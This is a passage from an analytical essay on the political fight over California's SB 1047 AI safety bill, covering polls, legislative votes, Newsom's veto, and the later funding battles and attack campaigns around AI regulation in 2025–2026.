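Astral Codex Ten called the capture charge "exactly wrong" because three of the biggest AI companies opposed the bill. That goes too far. The companies' lobbying is good evidence of what they wanted but much weaker evidence of what would have happened to their competitors, because a rule can hurt every company and still hurt the smaller ones more. Suppose complying costs any covered developer $2 million a year. That is 2 per cent of the cost of a $100 million model and 0.2 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion model. The bigger company would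 rather have no rule, but the rule still widens its lead. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, feared an effect of this kind when he told the New York Times that the bill would leave the most powerful AI with the biggest companies.

Anthropic and xAI fit the charge better, since both ended up favoring the bill and both had links to its backers. Musk supported the bill, and Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, paid $1 a year. But that salary is a weak motive, and Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI. This coverage contains no sign that he also hoped to slow down OpenAI.

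Anthropic's conduct is the most revealing because its requests are on record. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such regulation was premature. In its July letter, besides the change to enforcement, the company asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division and let developers write their own safety plans. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice and contributed to a disaster. Anthropic was asking for lighter obligations, although a company trying to keep out competitors would normally ask for heavier ones. It was also still a member of TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

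Anthropic's proposal might have helped the company in one way. A legal standard based on best practice favours companies whose practices become the standard, and Anthropic was known for its safety policies. A competitor with a different approach could have had to justify in court why it differed from Anthropic's. The advantage would have been modest, and OpenAI and Google, which also had safety teams, would have shared it.

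The August amendments weakened the bill, and Wiener said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, who still opposed the bill, complained that the changes would "appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for academics or open-source developers. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who run a group that wants more regulation, wrote in *California SB 1047* that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". This is the best-documented case of a company shaping SB 1047. Hostile writers were looking for evidence that the bill had been captured, but they largely passed over this case because Anthropic had asked for less regulation.

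## August to October 2024: what voters, lawmakers and the governor said about SB 1047

By August 2024, Californians following the debate over SB 1047 could have read that its backers were extremists, doomers or power-hungry. If such descriptions changed how anyone judged the bill, there should be evidence in the polls, the legislature's votes, or what members of Congress and Governor Newsom wrote. There is little evidence in any of these, and the Democrats who did most to stop the bill called it well-intentioned.

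### The polls and their questions

Two polls taken a week apart found very different levels of support for the bill among California voters. *Poll*, a release from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), put support at 65 per cent. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt 2024), from the polling firm Bold Decision, put it at only 28 per cent. AIPI also reported an earlier poll in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and a later one in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. It wrote the later poll's questions with Dean Ball, the policy writer who had attacked the bill in Pirate Wires.

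| Dates in 2024 | Pollster | Online sample | Margin of error (points) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 4.9 | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision | 1,005 likely voters | 3.1 | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Ball | 1,018 likely voters | 3.5 | 62% | 25% |

Most of the gap comes from the questions. Bold Decision's respondents read that the bill would set up a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". They also read that small start-ups could pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't "implement orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected such rules to drive companies and jobs out of California. Rosenblatt gave them no argument for the bill and did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or safety tests. In the previous question,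 he had told them that AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs in five years.

The question's claim about fines was badly misleading. Penalties were a share of training costs, so a first violation could bring a $20 million fine only if the model had cost $200 million to train, and no small start-up spends that much on a model. The claim about an agency had more basis, because the Frontier Model Division was still in the bill that week, but the question exaggerated the division's powers.

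Rosenblatt's memo does not name a client. Garrison Lovely, writing in The American Prospect, attributed the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which had got the result into a Politico newsletter just before the final floor votes. The Chamber's Denise Davis did not disown the poll and replied that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties, so the Chamber very probably commissioned it. Lovely supported the bill, but his quotation of the question matches the memo. He also reported that the Chamber did not publish the full results at first, so the newsletter's readers saw the numbers before they could check what Bold Decision had asked.

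AIPI has its own interest in the issue, since Daniel Colson founded it to press for rules against catastrophic risks from AI. It says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion". Its July poll described the bill as a law that would make companies "conduct safety tests" and hold them liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". Respondents then read arguments from both sides, including the opponents' warnings about red tape, departing companies and harm to small developers. The question was fairer than Bold Decision's, but it left out the audits and the new state office, and it used the phrase "appropriate precautions", which few people would oppose.

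Colson and Ball wrote the September question after critics complained about the earlier polls. It mentioned safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. The main argument it gave against the bill was now that the bill might centralise power in the industry by harming open-source AI. The result was almost the same as in AIPI's own August poll. The question put the supporters' case last, whereas July's had ended with the opponents' case, and this may have slightly raised support for the bill. It is still the best of these polls because a declared opponent of the bill helped write the question.

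The bill's sponsors also paid for polls, and these found the highest support, so the results across all the polls line up with the interests of whoever paid for them. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80 per cent of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and that David Binder Research had earlier found 77 per cent of California voters in favour.

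Most Californians may not have had a view on SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them. In AIPI's July survey, 59 per cent supported the bill, but later in the questionnaire only 47 per cent wanted their representatives to vote for it, and the share who were unsure had risen from 22 to 38 per cent. Almost half said a legislator's support for the bill would not affect their own vote. From these results, the governor could reasonably have concluded that a veto would be unpopular but would do him little political harm.

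Legislators did not follow the polls closely either. In AIPI's early August poll, 69 per cent of respondents wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 per cent preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only afterwards. Respondents also wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, by 56 per cent to 16. Ten days later, an Assembly committee abolished the Division and narrowed the state's power to fine developers before harm occurred.

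### What the pollsters asked about the backers

None of these questions mentioned the Center for AI Safety, Dustin Moskovitz or effective altruism, so nobody measured whether learning about them would have turned voters against the bill. Two of AIPI's questions came close to measuring this.

In July and August, AIPI told poll respondents that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". In August, 70 per cent agreed more with the supporters' arguments and 16 per cent with the opponents'. But the opponents' case also included a warning about lost innovation, and respondents had to judge the two together, so the poll didn't measure how many people believed the fear-mongering charge itself.

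In the September poll, respondents supported SB 1047 by 54 per cent to 28 on a question that gave arguments without names. On a second question, which named supporters and opponents of the bill, the margin narrowed to 48 per cent to 33. The supporters listed were most of the legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large service workers' union. The opponents listed were Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco mayor London Breed, various academic and civil society groups, and AI start-ups and investors. Democrats' support fell from 61 per cent on the first question to 50 on the second, while Republicans' support barely changed, from 46 to 47.

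Democrats may have followed Pelosi and Breed, or reacted against Musk. The two questions also gave different arguments, so the names may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is some reason to think that voters who know little about a bill judge it partly by who supports and opposes it. Naming Moskovitz might also have changed their answers, in either direction.

### The votes in Sacramento

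The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, but published counts of that vote differ. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom* gives 41–9, KQED gives 41–16, and Astral Codex Ten gives a final tally of 49–15. Reporters probably took their numbers at different times of day. The Prospect noted that the full count would come that night, and that day's *Assembly Daily Journal* (California State Assembly, 2024) records a member changing a vote on another bill after it had passed. The Senate then accepted the amendments by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

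These are comfortable majorities, but less impressive beside other votes. The Assembly's journal shows three contested Senate bills passing around midday on 28 August with 54, 59 and 59 votes. If 49–15 is right, SB 1047 got fewer ayes than any of them, and roughly twice as many of the members present that morning must not have voted on it as on the others, which is a polite way to decline to support a colleague's bill.

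Opposition had also grown in the Senate, from one vote to nine, even though the amendments had weakened the bill. The number of ayes fell by only three, so most of the new noes probably came from senators who had not voted in May. The summer's hostile articles, the warnings about prison, Google's and Meta's letters, and the intervention of senior Democrats in Washington all came between the two votes. The tallies don't show what effect each of these had.

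In public, legislators discussed the bill as an ordinary matter of regulation. At least two Republicans voted for it in the Assembly. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that Devon Mathis, a Republican from Visalia, told members before the vote that "you have to put guardrails".

### The letters from Congress and Pelosi's statement

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that innovation and safety were complementary and that he disagreed with several of her claims. On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress (Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, J. Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters) asked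 Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, but thought this one offered "very little public safety benefit" (Government Technology, *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*). Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, after an Assembly committee had amended the bill.

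Most of their objections concern the bill's provisions. Lofgren argued that the tests and standards needed for compliance did not exist yet. She wrote that holding developers liable for other people's misuse would discourage them from releasing open models, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. That last objection was weak by then, because AIPI had already described the shutdown duty in its July survey as covering only copies in the developer's possession. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged "great improvements", such as more public reporting. They still thought that the federal government should handle the matter, and that the way to stop someone making a biological weapon was to control the physical tools.

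They added that California could not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a dangerous model, which Californians could then download. That is partly right, since the bill covered only developers doing business in California. But it covered them wherever they were based, and most developers able to spend $100 million on a model did business there.

Lofgren's second complaint was that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms people could already see, such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. The later letter contrasts "speculative misuse" with scams and non-consensual pornography. The word "existential" may reflect how people talked about the bill's backers, since extinction is not on the bill's list of harms. Lofgren could have picked it up from hostile coverage, or equally from the bill's supporters, since even the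 Assembly staff's favourable analysis had mentioned extinction.

Her doubts also predated the bill. In December 2023 she had signed the Science Committee's letter complaining that AI safety research had no agreed scope or definitions. Lofgren and Eshoo repeated that complaint almost word for word in August, citing congressional testimony by the linguist Emily Bender and a 2020 paper co-written by Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had criticized Open Philanthropy's priorities in Politico. So one of the critics in the Politico coverage did influence the case against SB 1047, or was at least cited in it. Lofgren and Eshoo used Raji's paper to support an argument about the state of the research and did not mention Open Philanthropy.

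The Democrats were courteous about the people behind the bill. Lofgren told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions. Khanna, in a statement in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, appreciated "the intention behind SB 1047" but thought the bill would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses. Even the opposing coalition's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), published by the technology trade association NetChoice, granted that supporters had made several amendments in good faith. Its main objection was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Lofgren and Eshoo did worry about undue influence, but from the few large firms the bill covered, which they thought might sway regulators to protect their own power.

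Nancy Pelosi was blunter, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" in a statement of 16 August, which Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes. "Ill-informed" is the closest any of these Democrats came to criticizing the bill's backers, and it concerns their expertise. Pelosi called Fei-Fei Li, the expert she preferred, one of the world's top thinkers on AI. According to a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she did not mention that Li had founded an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

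Supporters replied partly by questioning the Democrats' motives. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a response from the co-sponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi made only a political point, that it was surprising for members of a gridlocked Congress to obstruct a state. Lovely went through donation records and found that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, investors and their employees, with Google the largest source. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

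Like Open Philanthropy's grants, these figures are a good reason to check what the recipients said but a weak reason to reject it. All three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many voters and donors work for technology companies, so they would have received much of this money whatever they thought of SB 1047. The $2.7 million also covers only three of the eight signers.

Politico reported another theory, that Pelosi wanted to weaken Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that people who thought so "don't know what they're talking about" and that her opposition had nothing to do with elections. The rivalry was real, but Lofgren and Khanna, who had no daughters competing for the seat, made similar criticisms.

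### Newsom's reasons

In his message of 29 September, Newsom shared the members' dislike of the bill's design but rejected two of their other arguments. He accepted that there was a problem to solve, and he disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". On this he differed from Lofgren and Eshoo and from OpenAI, which according to Fortune had warned him about a confusing patchwork of state laws.

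Newsom objected that the provisions were based on a model's size instead of its use. He wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something quite basic. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He came closest to doubting speculative risks when he asked for rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, but his complaint was about the evidence for this particular solution.

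Newsom wrote almost nothing about the bill's backers in his veto message. He called the bill well-intentioned and agreed with its author about acting early, but he did not mention the sponsors, their funders, effective altruism or extinction.

Astral Codex Ten did not believe the reasons in the governor's veto message. It said that nobody else rejected SB 1047 for regulating too few models. Opponents had demanded the exemption for small developers, and supporters had gladly given it. This is a fair criticism of half of the message. The other half, that the law should regulate how AI is used, had many supporters, and the NetChoice coalition had made much the same point. Astral Codex Ten's reply to that half is better. If terrorists modify a large open model to help build a weapon, a rule for users would apply to the terrorists, who will not comply.

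Newsom's later conduct supports both readings. He appointed advisers and signed SB 53 a year later, so his promise to return to the subject was sincere enough. But SB 53, like SB 1047, singles out the largest developers. Either he had changed his mind about regulating by size, or in 2024 he had objected less to that than to how heavy the duties were.

### Other explanations of the veto

Supporters of the bill mostly blamed the veto on money and friendship. Their fullest account appeared in Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote openly as a partisan and relied on anonymous sources from the campaign for the bill. It focuses on Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's closest allies, who "apparently lobbied against the bill". Conway had organised technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to help defeat it. The author admits not understanding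 why Conway cared about the bill, since he had no more invested in AI than many others. The author says only that "something vaguely similar probably applies" to Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator.

Conway is only part of the evidence for lobbying. Lovely reported that Y Combinator had hired its first California lobbyist, someone with close ties to Newsom. He also cited a Fast Company report that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney. Newsom had broken the state's COVID rules at Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant. This shows that opponents had access to the governor. Astral Codex Ten's image of an envelope full of banknotes is a joke, and there is no public record of what opponents told Newsom or of any promise he made.

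Conway is also an awkward example because he had donated to Wiener, who wrote the bill anyway. His money may have gained him more influence with Newsom than with Wiener, but the donations alone don't establish that.

Worry about the economy has better support in the documents. Newsom began his case by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) promoted an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. That forecast is hard to believe, because a company would have had to stop doing business in California to escape the bill. Researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that the idea of an exodus was nonsense. Newsom might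 still have feared one, since he would have known the industry mattered without hearing it from a donor. But nobody can cleanly separate this explanation from lobbying, because the lobbyists' main message was that the bill would hurt the economy.

Fear of losing companies and the advice of people he trusted were probably Newsom's main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) describes an "eclectic mix of critics" that included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and the eight House Democrats. Newsom, a Democrat, could veto the bill with all of them on his side. On the day of the veto he also announced a group of AI advisers, with Li listed first, so he had evidently been listening to at least one of the bill's prominent critics.

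Of the possible reasons for the bill's defeat, its supporters' reputation has the least evidence behind it. No official statement relies on it. This is only weak evidence against it, because politicians seldom insult an ally's friends in a formal letter, and Newsom may have heard and said harsher things in private. Astral Codex Ten's sources were well placed to notice if officials treated them as cranks, and their account doesn't list this among the causes of defeat. According to that account, they lost to people who had been "optimizing for political clout for decades", though people who lose tend to prefer that kind of explanation to one involving their own image.

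Reputation may have mattered more in deciding who joined the campaign. Astral Codex Ten recalled that socialists used to call AI doomers stooges of the technology companies, who talked up the danger to advertise the product. Its writer had taken this for a routine insult. After doomers and Google took opposite sides on SB 1047, socialist magazines treated the bill fairly. He began to think that the critics had been sincere and that their suspicion had been a real obstacle to an alliance.

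He quotes Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, who wrote that he used to dismiss most large claims about AI as hype, partly because they often came from people who had made inflated claims about cryptocurrency. Using the technology persuaded him that it was powerful and risky. Robinson distrusted Silicon Valley in general, not effective altruists in particular, but he had clearly judged a claim by its source and then found a better way to check it.

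House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) records Lofgren's satisfaction with the veto and her hope that Congress would act. The bill's sponsors, in statements released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, promised to keep going, and Nathan Calvin said the bill had started a national movement. Rob Wiblin, a host of the effective altruist podcast 80,000 Hours, asked whether people worried about extinction should now team up with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to back one much broader AI bill. Ball urged them not to, and suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and trying to pass one.

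## 2025 to mid-2026: the charge enters campaigns over later AI laws

Scott Wiener's next AI bill was close to what Ball had advised. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept SB 1047's requirement to publish safety plans and its whistleblower protections, but dropped its audits and its ban on releasing dangerous models. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. During those months, the accusation that rich believers were behind such laws spread from reporters to political organisations, which used it in podcasts, research reports and attack ads.

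### Paid fellows and paid reporters

The conservative Washington Examiner covered the Horizon fellows on 6 November 2025, two years after Politico's reports. Its article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, retold the story of the funding and reused Tim Stretton's 2023 complaint about conflicts of interest. It also added details that don't fit a story about a Democratic operation: Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recruited fellows too.

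The Examiner gave a more specific example of possible influence than Politico, which had relied on photographs and job descriptions. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. But the Examiner acknowledged that national security hawks want the same limits, so Banks might well have introduced the bill without any help.

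Horizon repeated its 2023 defence that it took no policy positions, and said its fellows spanned the ideological spectrum. The Examiner added that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Those essays are better evidence than Horizon's assurances because anyone can read them, but they don't show how many fellows held such views.

A second Washington Examiner story that month, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, described the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters placed at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News. Open Philanthropy was Tarbell's largest donor, and the programme had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter whose reporters tracked much of the election money in 2026.

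A newsroom that accepts a free reporter should tell its readers, as NBC did in the one case the Examiner described. NBC's Tarbell fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, and NBC disclosed that the institute helped to fund Tarbell. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said the fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. That may be true, but as with Horizon, a donor can increase coverage of a subject without influencing any individual article.

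The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles to show a slant and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have written as many such stories. Its examples also included deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' electricity use. Most of these are present harms, the kind that Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji had accused effective altruists of drawing attention away from. If articles about biased models and extinction both count as signs of the movement's influence, almost any critical story about AI will count.

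The claim had grown by the following spring. *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), a New York Post investigation, said that a "progressive cult-like movement" had embedded over 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms. Tarbell's 2024 and 2025 classes had a total of 23 fellows, so the Post was probably counting other kinds of connection as well. It named the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and said he used his column to solicit donations "to the cult". Klein did this in print under his own name, while "embedded" suggests that somebody had planted him there. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary on Tarbell's grants, likewise wrote of "hand-picked" reporters working "from the inside".

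### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the accusation its best-known name. He took it from a longer phrase, "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", the title of an article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI. The phrase came up around the end of May 2025 on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, in an episode whose title included "EA Cult Returns". Video Highlight's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an automated summary of the episode, gives the size of this complex as $1.6 billion.

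By early November Sacks had shortened the phrase to "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks argued in a post on X that "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Weiss-Blatt put the donors' total at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

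Sacks's phrase combines two different accusations, "industrial complex" and "cult." People in a cult believe what they say, while members of an industrial complex keep raising the alarm because they earn a living from it. Marc Andreessen had made both accusations in 2023, but he separated the sincere "Baptists" from the "bootleggers" who profit.

His evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The gap is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize a technology the government promotes. Better evidence would show whether American opinion soured as the grants grew, or whether people were more positive about AI in similar countries where the movement spent less.

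Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and defends it, made a good objection when he told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are "not the ones the billionaires talk about", and listed cheating, bias and job loss. A successful billion-dollar campaign about extinction would probably have made extinction one of the public's main fears. Sacks could reply that the campaign might still have made people uneasy about AI in general, but he would need evidence that separated its effect from that of people's own experience with chatbots and employers.

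Weiss-Blatt called the network a "top down" movement, while Adelstein thought it "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's map shows hundreds of separate organisations, many of which share funders and vocabulary. A common funder makes their opinions less independent but does not amount to a plot. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders of both parties agreed.

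### Two networks of political money

In August 2025 the opponents of state AI laws launched their own organisation, Leading the Future (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and Ron Conway, the investor whom supporters of SB 1047 had blamed for the veto. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the super PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

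Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes a Wired report by Taylor Lorenz, who found that marketing agencies were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's warnings about Chinese AI. Safety groups also ran influencer campaigns, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeated Sacks's phrase in its story about them.

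Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who works for a group critical of the industry, also linked Build American AI to two accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", played an extreme safety advocate and posted a picture of an assault rifle. Garrison Lovely, who had covered SB 1047 for The Nation, describes both accounts in his newsletter, Obsolete. If the link is real, some of the evidence that doomers are dangerous fanatics came from people working for their opponents.

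OpenAI denied funding either organisation and said Brockman gave in a personal capacity. Lovely reported that Brockman had donated $25 million and that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had helped set up the super PAC, though Lehane said he was no longer involved in running it. In June the director of Build American AI, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, and OpenAI again denied being one. Brockman's donation is certain, but OpenAI's and Leamer's accounts conflict on whether the company itself gave money.

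The former Democratic congressman Brad Carson runs Public First, which he created to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million. Carson objected when reporters called it an Anthropic tool. He said it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations, according to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). But Public First's parent nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check how much of the $30 million came from effective altruists. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million of his own.

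"Billionaire-backed" therefore fairly described both networks. Carson made much the same point, describing the contest as one between "two philosophical movements" and adding that "all of them have wealthy supporters".

### The $43 billion machine

The largest figures in this dispute came from the Bull Moose Project, a Trump-aligned advocacy group that published a report on effective altruist donors and Anthropic in spring 2026. The report's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a "$43 billion pipeline" for left-of-centre causes, dark money and AI regulation. The group says these donors have already "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion.

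The second figure, 86 per cent of the total, is money that nobody had yet donated. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued each pledge at $5.4 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation and a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8 per cent of it. Seven pledges at that rounded value come to $37.8 billion. Without the rounding they would come to $38.3 billion, so Bull Moose very probably took its figure from Transformer or from someone who had.

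Transformer included several caveats that the Bull Moose summary leaves out. The valuation could collapse, the founders might not follow through, and much of the money might go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. The article disclosed that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, but it was hardly promotional. It discussed at length the danger that Anthropic's staff would fund the nonprofits meant to check the company's work.

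The $5.9 billion is more solid, but most of it has little to do with AI. Two-thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is Coefficient Giving's grants for everything from vaccines to AI policy. That is close to the organisation's own total in late 2025, which has since grown to $7 billion, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Next Web reported that Coefficient expected to give roughly $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, though Coefficient called that a one-off surge.

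Even critics' estimates of the AI spending are much smaller. The All-In podcast's $1.6 billion would be 27 per cent of the $5.9 billion and less than 4 per cent of the "machine". The comparison is rough because the two lists of donors probably differ, but it favours Bull Moose because it uses the higher of the two totals that Sacks's side used.

Three accounts of the political donations contradict one another. Each applies the same percentage to something different, and it is unlikely to be right for all three. According to the summary, 99.8 per cent of $611 million in "combined political giving" went to Democrats. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti applied the percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post, as quoted by Pixel Envy, said the $611 million had gone to candidates, dark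 money groups and AI safety organisations, and that 99.8 per cent of the candidates were Democrats.

The summary attributes $135 million of the $611 million to Moskovitz, all of it for Democrats. Moskovitz was a large Democratic donor long before there were any AI safety bills. The Washington Examiner notes that he pledged $20 million in 2016 to help Hillary Clinton defeat the Republican nominee. The summary also lists Reid Hoffman among the big donors, but Astral Codex Ten had suspected him of helping to kill SB 1047, which makes him an unlikely funder of a campaign for AI regulation.

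Election filings give some idea of how much political money did concern AI. Super PACs that favoured AI safety laws had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), which used Transformer's compilation of federal records. That is under 5 per cent of $611 million. The figure excludes lobbying and direct donations to candidates, but by early March Anthropic's employees had given only about $400,000 directly to four candidates who favoured such laws.

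Other outlets repeated Bull Moose's totals with fewer distinctions. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) wrote that the movement had poured billions into "trying to shape the debate about the future of AI" and gave the $5.9 billion as the total, without saying that the sum included money for vaccines. The New York Post quoted Leamer on the recklessness of "AI doomerism", and Pixel Envy complained that the Post never mentioned who funded his group. Pixel Envy also noted that Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, an organisation overseen by Trump's former chief of staff.

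The Examiner focused mainly on Humans First, a group of Trump supporters who wanted AI regulated. The group had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy, and some of Trump's allies suspected the group was a front. Its leader, Amy Kremer, had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She said she had taken no money from Moskovitz and didn't know who he was. She also said he had not funded the center for years, which fits Open Philanthropy's exit grant of October 2023.

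In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Such a requirement would be stricter than anything in SB 1047's final text. Reporters can fairly examine the group's origins, but those origins can't explain why Bannon would agree with it. Kremer said her own concern came from stories about chatbots manipulating children.

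### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act and in October 2025 entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. The super PAC had opposed his original bill. It accepted the modified version that became law, according to Brown and colleagues, but kept attacking him.

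The first advertisement, in December, said Bores's bill would hand AI to "Albany bureaucrats" and crush innovation. It then said he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. A later mailer claimed that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress". *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026) dates the mailer to March.

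The mailer was based on a real donation. State filings confirm that Bores received more than $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network, according to TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores*. But the mailer presented the donation as current, when it dated from the 2022 elections, before Bankman-Fried's conviction, and the same network had supported over 196 members of Congress. The word "buddies" had a little more support, since Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that Bores's new donors included employees of Coefficient Giving and the effective altruist careers group 80,000 Hours. Still, working for an organisation in the same movement as Bankman-Fried is weak evidence of friendship with him.

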